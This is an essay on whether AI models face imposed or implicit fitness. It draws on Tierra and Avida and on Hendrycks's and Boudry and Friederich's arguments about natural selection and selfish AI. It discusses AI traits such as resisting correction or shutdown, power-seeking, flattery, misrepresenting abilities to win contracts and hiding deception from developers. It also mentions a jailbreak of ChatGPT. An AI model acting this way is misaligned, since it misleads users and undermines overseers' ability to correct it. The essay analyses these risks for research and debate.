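# Whether AI models selected by markets and developers face imposed or implicit fitness

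## Two ways fitness is set in artificial life

Artificial life researchers build evolving populations of programs inside computers, partly to study evolution and partly to use it. They can set what counts as success in a population in two ways. One is to write down a measure of success and have the computer copy the programs that score best. The other is to let the programs copy themselves without scoring them, so that success consists only in having many copies that last.

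AI models also form a kind of population. Developers build new models from older ones, customers adopt some and ignore others, and companies switch off those that fall behind. Whether this process resembles imposed or implicit fitness matters because imposed fitness favours whatever scores well, while implicit fitness favours whatever spreads.

### The Lewontin conditions

Both arrangements produce evolution, and for the same reason. The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and those rates pass from parents to offspring. The third is stricter than it needs to be. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the case of a population in which tall individuals have more offspring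 for one generation only. If height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even though the advantage has gone. Lewontin's own later wording allows for this, and in that looser form the Lewontin conditions are:

1. Variation: members of the population differ in their traits.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Differences in reproduction: variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of offspring.

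Together these conditions are enough for evolution by selection. Heredity can be quite loose, since parent and offspring only have to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. The third condition needs a small correction, because how fast individuals reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they leave. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, type A splits in two every day and type B every two days. Every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, but A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41. A population that starts with equal numbers of each has 32 As for each B after ten days.

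The listed conditions can be met whatever the reason one variant leaves more offspring than another. Lewontin was explicit about this, and he did not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in a broth with excess food meet the conditions if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that the standard summaries do not distinguish natural from artificial selection, which he does not consider a fault because biological theory does not need the distinction. Animals bred on a stud farm and animals living wild on a savannah can both meet the conditions. So if AI models vary, inherit traits and spread unequally because of those traits, they evolve, but this does not settle who or what the selector is, meaning whoever or whatever determines which variants multiply and which disappear.

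### Imposed fitness: the genetic algorithm

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares one common method to horse breeding. The experimenter writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate's behaviour numerically, and the computer breeds from the high scorers. The paper's example is evolving a stable walk for a legged robot.

A genetic algorithm is the standard program for such work. In outline, it generates a random batch of controllers, each a string of numbers that sets how the robot's legs move. It runs each controller, measures how far the robot gets before it falls, and ranks the controllers by distance. It then replaces the lowest-ranked controllers with copies of the highest-ranked, after altering a few numbers in each copy or splicing two strings together. It repeats the process with the new batch for as many rounds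 as the experimenter chooses.

This is imposed fitness, because an outside selector sets the criterion and decides which variants to copy. Even the controller that walks best has no machinery for copying itself; the algorithm does that. In *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, the physicist Chris Adami concludes that such a system can never learn anything outside the bounds set by its fitness function.

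Experimenters who impose a fitness criterion still do not always get what they want. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes of digital evolution surprising the people who ran it. In one category of these, populations maximised the fitness function in ways nobody had intended. An imposed criterion rewards what it measures, which may be a poor proxy for what the selector wanted.

### Implicit fitness: Tierra

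Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, created the best-known population without a fitness function. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which he placed a single program that could copy itself.

The programs run in a block of memory, which Ray calls the soup, with room for about 60,000 instructions. The first program, the ancestor, is 80 instructions long and only reproduces. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a free block of that length from the operating system and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. When it has finished, it releases the copy, which gets its own virtual processor and starts reproducing in the same way. The ancestor's first reproduction takes 839 steps.

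The operating system uses a routine that Ray calls the slicer to give each program in turn a short time on the processor. It also introduces mutations by flipping bits at random. About one bit flips somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions the system executes. The rate is higher during copying, at about one flip for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions a program copies.

A second routine, the reaper, begins killing programs when the soup is about 80 per cent full. It keeps a queue and kills the program at the top, while newborn programs join at the bottom. Programs that keep producing errors move up the queue, and programs that carry out certain difficult instructions without errors move down, so faulty programs die early and old ones tend to die eventually. Once the soup is full, which takes about 375 copies of the ancestor, a program can reproduce only in space that others vacate.

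Nothing in this cycle compares the programs with a goal. Fitness here is implicit, which is to say that success lies only in how many copies of a variant come to exist and last. Adami, who ran his own experiments in Tierra, wrote the measure down. Let t_g be the number of instructions a program must execute to make one offspring, and t_a the number it gets to execute each time the slicer comes round. If it lives through N rounds, it leaves N × t_a / t_g offspring. In a full soup births match deaths, so the average program leaves one. Write α for t_a / t_g, and, apart from small corrections for movements in the reaper's queue, the number of offspring d is

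d = α / ⟨α⟩

where the angle brackets mean the average over the whole soup. A program can therefore get ahead by needing less work per copy or by getting hold of more processor time. Tierra's populations evolved both.

### What evolved there

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports a run in which programs shrank from 80 instructions to 22 and the processor cycles needed to make a copy fell from 839 to 146, a 5.75-fold gain in efficiency. In other runs that differed only in their random numbers, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. One program from the end of a very long run copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. It also had another adaptation that doubled its share of processor time.

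Other programs reproduced by exploiting their neighbours. Tierra stops a program from writing in another's memory but lets it read and execute the code there. Flipping one bit in the ancestor's instruction 42 turns the marker for its copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but near a full-length program they reproduce by running its copying routine on themselves.

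Ray called them parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They harm the host only by competing with it, and they compete well because they have less to copy. But they depend on the host's code, so when hosts become scarce, parasites cannot find it, accumulate errors and die, and the hosts recover.

Some programs then evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two programs of a 79-instruction type, the parasite soon died out, though it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Populations of 79-instruction programs kept parasites out for long periods, but in some runs 51-instruction parasites eventually overcame this resistance. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against a resistant host, and only one could infect it.

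Hyper-parasites also appeared. One is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite begins to run the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite's code does not return control. It replaces the location and length in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, and from then on the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite. In Adami's formula, this amounts to a larger t_a for the hyper-parasite, taken from another program.

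Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving rather uniform populations. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to their own kind then evolved from these populations. They were followed by 27-instruction cheats, which sat between two of these programs and captured the processor as control passed from one to the other.

Ray had written none of these relationships into the system. A program could multiply by copying itself efficiently or by living off a neighbour, and a count of copies does not distinguish between the two. Parasites could also help preserve diversity. In one experiment, Ray switched mutation off and started with twenty size classes of host, of which eight were left after 30 million instructions. In a run of the same length that included a parasite, sixteen size classes survived, counting the parasite's own.

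### How much the designer still decides

Ray avoided a preset fitness function because he thought it would limit what could evolve. "Such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection," he wrote. If the simulator does the copying, its designer has to decide in advance which programs get copied, whereas if programs copy themselves, new ways of exploiting a neighbour can change what it takes to succeed without anyone having to anticipate them. Ray's general rule is that the entity responsible for replication determines the fitness function. He also acknowledged a drawback, quoting the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that evolve their own criteria would be of little use to us because those criteria might well diverge from ours.

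Human choices still constrain Tierra's programs. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reports an objection from the researcher Thomas Miconi and others that even where programs reproduce themselves, a programmer has to design some of the reproductive process beforehand. Taylor thinks the amount depends on how the virtual world represents the boundary between organism and environment. Adami concedes in a footnote that the user's choice of environment dictates selection in Tierra, and suggests "internal" and "external" selection as more accurate terms than natural and artificial.

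Ray could set the slicer to give each program a turn on the processor proportional to its length raised to some power, and his choice of power decided whether evolution shrank programs or lengthened them. If every program gets the same turn, short ones win, because t_g is smaller for shorter programs while t_a is the same for all. At a power of one, length gives no advantage. Above one, selection favours long programs, and in one run under selection for size they grew past 23,000 instructions. The reaper isn't neutral either, since it penalises errors, and Adami notes that a user could also move programs down its queue as a reward for a chosen task. Even the parasites depended on a language that lets one program find and run another's code. Taylor points out that interactions the language didn't support could never appear, and that each run eventually settled into stasis.

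In later work, *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) reduced the designer's role by removing the hand-written ancestor. They filled a soup with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a program that could overwrite itself, then split it and put the halves back. Self-copying programs took hold in 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds, without any fitness function. The choice of programming language still mattered, since self-copying programs are possible in one minimal language but none has arisen there.

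The designer does shape the outcome, as the objection says, but the distinction still holds. Organisms in nature also live under conditions they did not choose. In Tierra, nobody inspects a variant and decides whether to copy it. Ray set the rules by which programs got processor time and memory, and parasitism succeeded under those rules although he had never asked for it. The distinction becomes less clear as the rules get more specific, because an environment that rewards particular behaviour in fine detail is close to being a score.

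Avida, which Adami built with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown in 1993, falls in the blurred area between imposed and implicit fitness. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) explains that the experimenter can also list tasks, such as adding two numbers, and give extra processor cycles to any program that performs one. The extra cycles speed up the program's copying, so the reward enters Adami's formula through t_a. Success still depends on making copies, but the experimenter's criterion heavily influences which programs can make them quickly. In one Avida study of how complex features evolve, the experimenters rewarded nine tasks of rising difficulty, and Taylor concludes that they had engineered the drive towards complexity into the environment themselves. Ray had a similar plan for Tierra, which was to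 put useful code inside the programs and reward them with processor time for how well it ran.

### Three questions for any population

The three systems differ in ways that a few plain questions bring out, and the same questions apply to AI models.

1. Who makes the copies? In a genetic algorithm the algorithm makes them. In Tierra and Avida the programs do, with memory and processor time that the operating system hands out.
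2. Who sets the criterion? The experimenter writes it outright in a genetic algorithm and pays for parts of it in Avida. In Tierra nobody writes one, though the slicer and the reaper tilt the odds.
3. Who can delete? A genetic algorithm discards the low scorers. Tierra's reaper works through its queue by a fixed rule, but above the reaper stood Ray, who had thought about what would happen without that backstop. Programs evolving in the machine code of real computers, he warned, might turn into viruses that keep changing and are hard to eradicate. He therefore confined Tierra to a simulated computer, outside which its programs were only data.

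## The case that market competition already amounts to natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition determines so many of people's decisions about AI that natural selection may be what really shapes it. People copy today's AI models and can delete them, which makes their selection look more like a genetic algorithm than like Tierra, but Hendrycks argues that this human control matters less than it seems.

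Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries may weaken safety measures until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish, though nobody set out to make them so. Some developers might still build unselfish agents, but Hendrycks expects less scrupulous ones to outcompete them. He writes mostly about future agents, but thinks the process has already begun.

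### How AI meets the Lewontin conditions

Hendrycks expects many different AI agents rather than a single all-powerful one, which would provide the variation that natural selection requires. Someone who wants an assistant will adapt a general model to their needs, while an army or a profit-seeking company will want something else. Users will also set different limits on their agents. For example, one firm may tell its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible firm may tell its agent not to get caught.

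Heredity, which he calls retention, can occur when developers copy a model outright or adjust an earlier version, or when an AI imitates another's behaviour. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats fine-tuning from a parent model as inheritance, and notes that models with high benchmark scores attract more use and so gain more descendants.

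That leaves differences in reproduction. Hendrycks defines an AI's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and the main route he describes is adoption. When a product sells well, its supplier keeps improving it and competitors imitate it. In his example, users left the Internet Explorer browser as it became slow and incompatible with many sites. Microsoft moved on to Edge, which it built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

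This part of the argument is hard to dispute because the conditions are so easy to meet. Hendrycks lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres among the things that evolve, and he does not claim that all of them are dangerous. He worries about AI agents because they can act flexibly and without supervision, so a bad trait can do far more damage in an agent than in a car.

### Selfishness without intent

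Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would lose out to the killers' genes. Similarly, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it has no concept of a human. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret.

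The definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary technology, such as the power loom, which spread at the expense of hand weavers. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness in this sense does not always mean grabbing power or staying alive. An agent might spread its information better by giving up resources to make offspring, or by sacrificing itself for close relatives.

He lists four traits that could make an AI spread:

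- Being useful, since people adopt what helps them.
- Only seeming useful. Developers reward models for answers that people believe to be true, so when people are mistaken, they reward the mistake. Telling users what they want to hear can pay off for the same reason.
- Being hard to switch off. If one AI is simple to deactivate and another is tangled up in a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to keep the one it can't easily remove.
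- Seeking power. An agent with more influence and resources can achieve more for whoever deployed it, which encourages them to use it more widely.

Some experimental evidence supports the concern that markets can reward AI systems for merely seeming useful. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe work by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions over time. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Because each agent adapted individually, the result shows that deception can succeed in a market, but it does not show selection across a population.

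Being hard to switch off most directly affects who does the selecting. An owner who depends on a system too much to delete it has lost some control over reproduction, even if the off switch still works.

### Has competition already eroded safety?

Hendrycks thinks the history of AI shows competition favouring models with fewer and fewer safety properties. He starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched through possible moves using explicit rules that people could inspect and components with known functions. In the 2010s the field turned to deep learning, in which a network learns how to do a task from data or practice. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, and the same method worked for Go. It was more versatile than Deep Blue, but people could no longer inspect the program to see why it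 made a move.

Large language models took this further by acquiring abilities their developers had not anticipated. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to make it refuse such requests. Hendrycks observes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them.

Developers did give up systems they could inspect for systems that performed better, but competition may not have been the reason, since a developer with no rivals would also have preferred methods that worked. Deep Blue was safe largely because it could only play chess. Hendrycks says that transparency, modularity and mathematical guarantees were lost. Losing them makes selfish behaviour harder to detect, but it isn't evidence that selfish behaviour has spread. He grants that some economic incentives favour safety and says that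 the desire for performance outweighs them, but he doesn't measure either.

### Why Hendrycks sets artificial selection aside

In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why the main paper doesn't distinguish artificial from natural selection, despite the obvious objection that AI selection is artificial because people choose which AIs to build and keep. He argues that people who are nominally in control often have to do what competition demands, so they select whatever keeps them competitive, which may be quite different from what they would choose if they were free to put safety first. He thinks selecting an AI to be more competitive can easily be called natural selection, and on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He also cites Godfrey-Smith's view that biology can do without the distinction.

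He also argues that a developer who selects against selfish traits may end up with a less competitive agent, and that someone else can still build a selfish one. The developer may also act too late, once people depend on an agent, which he compares to trying to shut down the internet and redesign it to be secure. He says that anyone who dismisses natural selection as negligible has to argue either that it won't occur or that it will be weak because AIs adapt slowly, differ little and face little competition.

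The appendix makes a good case that developers are not free to choose any criterion they like, but they still do the selecting. A dairy farmer who must breed for milk or go bankrupt also has little freedom, yet a cow that became more fertile without giving more milk would gain nothing while the farmer controlled the breeding. Competition pushes all farmers to breed for milk. To show that fitness is implicit, Hendrycks needs cases in which a trait spreads whether or not it serves the people doing the selecting, and his best candidate is being hard to switch off. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who with Simon Friederich sees AI development as closer to domestication, adds in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection does not by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous.

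### What the Price equation can and cannot show

Hendrycks also says that the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, formally justifies each of the Lewontin conditions and contains no reference to genes. The biologist Steven Frank derives the equation in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012).

Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a fraction q_i of the population, scores z_i on some trait and has fitness w_i, which here means the relative number of copies it leaves. A bar over a letter marks the population average. The fraction of the next population that descends from type i is

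q_i′ = q_i × w_i / w̄

Write Δz_i for the average difference between type i's descendants and type i itself. The change in the population's average score is then

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ Δz_i

The sum on the left is the part due to selection, where some types leave more than their share of descendants. The sum on the right covers everything that makes descendants differ from their parents. Price wrote the same thing in statistical notation:

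Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

E is an average over the original population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high scorers tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

Suppose that three equally common models score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on willingness to accept correction from people, and that copies are exact, so the Δz term is zero.

| Score | Copies if resisting correction pays | Resulting share | Copies if accepting correction pays | Resulting share |
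|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1/3 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Average score afterwards | | 0.4 | | 0.6 |

Average correctability starts at 0.5. If the least correctable model leaves the most copies, the covariance is −0.1 and the average falls to 0.4. If the copy numbers are reversed, the covariance is +0.1 and the average rises to 0.6. The population meets the Lewontin conditions equally well in both cases.

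Developers can also act through the other term. If they retrained every descendant in the first case to score 0.1 higher than its parent, the average would stay at 0.5, despite selection against accepting correction.

Frank stresses that the equation is an exact identity for any population whose members we can match to their ancestors. Critics have called it a tautology, a word Frank had used himself, but he thinks it is valuable because it separates selection from everything else. It doesn't explain why a type left more copies, though, so it applies equally to Tierra and a stud farm. It also doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. Hendrycks concludes that, once the basic conditions hold, the only open question is how intense the evolutionary pressure will be, but the direction of that pressure is open too.

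Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows how much the direction of selection can depend on what a market pays for. They ran populations of twenty agents for 25 rounds, all using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Every agent earned money for submitting an answer to an arithmetic problem. In one market, agents paid a fine for a wrong answer, while in the other they paid for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote, with no fine for errors. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones running reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts.

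Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where errors were costly. Where tokens were costly, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although accuracy itself had no price. Agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately, so selection for brevity also favoured wrong answers. In a control condition with random removals, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. If such a drift were consistent, it would come from the rewording and belong in the equation's other term.

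This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can spread a harmful trait without anyone intending it, since the agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback. But the harm came from an incomplete criterion, as in Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes. The customer kept paying for wrong answers, and changing the payment rule reversed the result. This is imposed fitness, and Pilgrim and colleagues themselves liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

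### Selection beneath the designer's criteria

A more radical argument is that selection for self-propagation continues whatever criteria designers impose. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, an online essay by a writer who publishes as Remmelt, applies it to "fully autonomous AI", meaning AI that could keep itself going without people. Remmelt considers Hendrycks's claims roughly right but thinks they miss some of the underlying dynamics.

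Remmelt argues that even a single superintelligence would contain an evolving population. Hardware wears out, so the system would have to keep using its existing parts to make new ones. These parts would differ slightly in code and physical configuration, and some variants would be maintained and reproduced more than others. To deny that evolution would occur, you would have to assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever had the slightest advantage.

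The system could still pursue a goal and correct its own errors. But *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (Remmelt, 2025) points out that a control algorithm works only through digital processing, whereas evolution works through every interaction between the components and their surroundings. No controller could track all these effects, and the variants that escaped correction would be the ones to spread. The essay compares these variants to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats and reaches its next host when a cat eats the rat.

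This is fully implicit fitness, but it depends on machines that reproduce their own hardware. While people still build the chips and choose what runs on them, the argument gives little reason to think hidden selection outweighs their choices. The argument also assumes that useful variants keep arising and escaping correction. One commenter replied that computers already copy software perfectly on an enormous scale.

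Another commenter accepted that a very large system might eventually produce AIs optimised purely for propagation, but asked how long it would take. The commenter expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AIs so good at minimising errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. Remmelt answered that AI would start with abilities that took life billions of years to evolve, and could spread code in milliseconds and reproduce hardware in weeks rather than decades, but admitted being unable to calculate actual rates. The essay still puts human extinction at most hundreds of years away, and supports this with a long-run trend in technology's energy use, which doesn't measure selection.

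How quickly a trait spreads depends on the strength of selection as well as the speed of copying, so fast copying alone does not settle the question. The essay quotes a calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The time is roughly inversely proportional to the advantage, so an advantage a thousand times smaller would need about 768,000 generations. Neither side of the exchange estimates how large the advantage would be after error correction. A mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) likewise makes the timescale depend on both the speed of selection and the number of AI generations per human generation. In that model, AIs can stay aligned for a while after people lose control, even if selection no longer favours alignment,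 so good behaviour early on would not show that the commenter was right.

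## The case that AI models are bred by people

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), reply to Hendrycks by separating two claims that he treats as one. They accept that AI models meet the Lewontin conditions and that natural selection in the wild tends to produce selfish creatures. But they think AI models are more like dogs and dairy cows than wild animals, because people decide which models to develop and release. They think this holds even when companies compete ruthlessly.

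### Where AI sits in a Darwinian space

The Lewontin conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them to different degrees. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith placed populations in "Darwinian spaces". Each dimension is a property that varies by degree, such as how accurately a population's members reproduce, or how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck.

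In paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, the members of a population vary a lot and copy themselves accurately but not perfectly. The fitness landscape is also fairly smooth, meaning that a small change in traits usually makes only a small difference to reproductive success. Marginal cases lack some of these properties. Empires, for example, compete and grow but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating.

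Boudry and Friederich compare AI with the paradigm cases in four main ways.

- **Source of variation.** In organisms, variation comes from mutation and from the shuffling of genes. The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce the errors at least a hundredfold. Computers can copy a model exactly, so today's models differ mainly because developers changed something on purpose. Boudry and Friederich think it is unclear whether design or copying error will supply most of the variation in future, and complain that Hendrycks doesn't say.
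- **Size of steps.** Biological evolution mostly moves by small genetic changes, while engineers can replace a whole design at once. They can do this because they partly understand what they are building. Aircraft designers, for instance, used trial and error but also knew some aerodynamics.
- **Inheritance.** In paradigm cases, offspring inherit only from their parents, which biologists call vertical transmission. AI developers also borrow from rivals and from published work, so traits move horizontally between lineages.
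- **Direction of selection.** In the wild, nobody chooses which variants survive. Developers and customers choose AI models with some idea of what they want from them.

Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens as lineages mix. This seems too strong, since bacteria also swap genes with unrelated neighbours, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Such horizontal transmission weakens the tie between a trait and the lineage it arose in, but it can make the trait spread faster.

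The case that people breed AI models relies most on the claim that people direct selection, and this is its stronger part. People can direct evolution by choosing which variants to make or which to keep, and choosing which to keep matters more. If variants arose entirely at random but a breeder kept only the obedient ones, the population would still become more obedient.

### Control of reproduction

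Boudry and Friederich take their test for domestication from biology, where the usual criterion is whether people control an animal's reproduction. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, a study of Darwin's terms, reports that acclimatisation societies were already using this criterion in the second half of the 19th century. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

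The test suits the argument because, as in Ray's rule for digital organisms, whoever controls reproduction determines which traits succeed.

AI models easily qualify as bred by people. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers may use genetic algorithms or let a system improve parts of itself, but people still decide whether to launch, modify or abandon the result.

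Some biologists reject the test itself. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) note that 76 to 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control, and call the division between artificial and natural selection a false dichotomy. They define domestication as evolution in response to an environment people have created, and consider a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else.

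Under that definition, an AI model that copied itself between data centres without permission would still count as domestic, because it would need electricity and hardware that people maintain. The definition would therefore hide the difference between imposed and implicit fitness, though it may work well for dogs and sparrows. Control of reproduction is the more useful test here.

### Two meanings of natural selection

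Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks changes definitions partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, then says that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, which is a generalisation about blind selection. They say that calling breeding a kind of natural selection is only a choice of wording, but that the term must keep the same meaning throughout an argument.

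Dogs meet the Lewontin conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, partly by putting down dogs that attack people. We already know that breeders like floppy ears, so although spaniels' genes could also be described as "selfish" ones that use floppy ears to manipulate us, that description explains little.

The charge holds against any direct inference from the Lewontin conditions to selfishness. It doesn't refute everything Hendrycks says, because he also describes how particular bad traits, such as only seeming useful or being hard to switch off, could help a model succeed in a market. These possibilities would be worrying under either definition.

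Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and these dogs sometimes attack their owners. An army that keeps whichever AI is best at killing the enemy has domesticated it in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Boudry's 2026 reply to critics, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, adds the example of cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. Cigarettes did enormous harm, but the harm came from people pursuing profit.

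### What selection acts on in machine learning

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view by looking at how developers train AI. He published his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. The later version contrasts a "creature frame", in which we expect AI to behave like an animal with its own drives, with a "resource frame", in which AI is a pool of abilities that people can organise.

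Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and an organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on. Every living thing descends from a line of ancestors, going back billions of years, that all reproduced. Self-preservation is therefore basic to animals, and their intelligence evolved because it helped them survive and reproduce.

In machine learning, Drexler says, selection acts on other things:

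- Parameters, the numbers inside a model. Training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on its training tasks.
- Architectures, the designs for how a model processes information. Researchers keep those that learn efficiently and perform well.
- Training procedures, which developers keep if they reliably produce useful systems.

Developers also choose training data by its effect on the resulting model. None of these criteria rewards a system for its own continued existence. Training also differs from natural selection in that it uses information from each poor intermediate version of a model to adjust the next, whereas a dead organism contributes nothing further to evolution.

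Often there is no clear individual to preserve. One AI product may use dozens of models, each only briefly. Copies of a model can also share what they learn through a common update, so the knowledge outlasts any particular copy.

Drexler's claim is about what happens by default, and he allows for exceptions. Models learn from text by and about people, who want to stay alive and often want power, so models can reproduce those patterns. He thinks such learned behaviour depends on context and is easier to change than a basic drive. By contrast, thousands of years of breeding haven't removed the survival instinct from cattle, as Boudry (2025) observes in *The Selfish Machine*.

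Selection also acts on whole models. Companies release some models, withdraw others, and build new ones from those that succeed. Drexler recognises this when he says that people deploy systems according to how well those systems serve human purposes, which he compares to breeding animals. So even without a survival term in training, selection between models could favour those that are harder to replace, if customers happened to prefer them.

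He emphasises the danger that AI will become too good at pleasing people. Social media companies selected algorithms for engagement, and the algorithms caused addiction and polarisation by doing what they were selected to do. He fears that AI will do similar damage to people's judgement and values.

Drexler also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs do not. That may be a fair reply to someone who thinks intelligence always brings a will to power. It doesn't answer Hendrycks, who agrees that some developers could build unselfish AI and expects the market to select against it.

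### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich respond to the market argument by comparing AI with two other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Engineers learned more about aircraft and governments imposed regulations, but passengers also wanted safety, so airlines competed to provide it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

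Nuclear safety standards rose over the decades, although some early critics had predicted that rival operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents and waste. Apart from the technology's own safety, Boudry mainly credits public fear of radiation for this record, and he thinks regulation has become excessive.

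These cases show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but they are less helpful for predicting its effect on AI. Airline passengers have an obvious reason to care about crashes, whereas a company that buys a risky AI agent may pass much of the risk on to other people. Nuclear power became safer under strict regulation, so it isn't good evidence about competition alone. Hendrycks also objects that radiation may spread after a meltdown but does not plan ways around the people trying to contain it.

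Boudry thinks even states racing for military advantage have no reason to want selfish AI. A government may want robots that kill its enemies, but not robots that might turn on it. This is true of what governments want, though a government in a hurry may accept a poorly tested weapon.

### Breadth and opacity

Boudry and Friederich concede two differences that could make AI harder to regulate than nuclear technology. One is its range of uses. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, and restrict a few critical steps towards a bomb, such as enriching uranium. AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by concentrating political power, and regulators may not foresee them all.

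They reply that wide use also means many kinds of testing and many safety requirements, all set by people with some foresight. They see no reason for this mixture of pressures to favour selfishness, even if it fails to make AI safe. This reply works if the testers want different things, but it is weaker if nearly every buyer rewards the same trait, such as an agent's ability to keep going without asking permission.

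The other difference is that engineers understand the inside of a deep learning system much less well than they understand how a reactor works. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders were in the same position for most of history, choosing plants and animals by their visible traits and knowing nothing about DNA. Sometimes this went badly, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

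The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with dog breeding understates the danger. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that people will only be able to test complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but repeats that dog breeders succeeded without knowing genetics.

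Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an AI, unlike a dog, could understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness in order to survive. They object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, they say, models would have to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without provoking an effective response from developers. Boudry adds that when labs find a model behaving deceptively, they retrain it and select against the behaviour in later releases.

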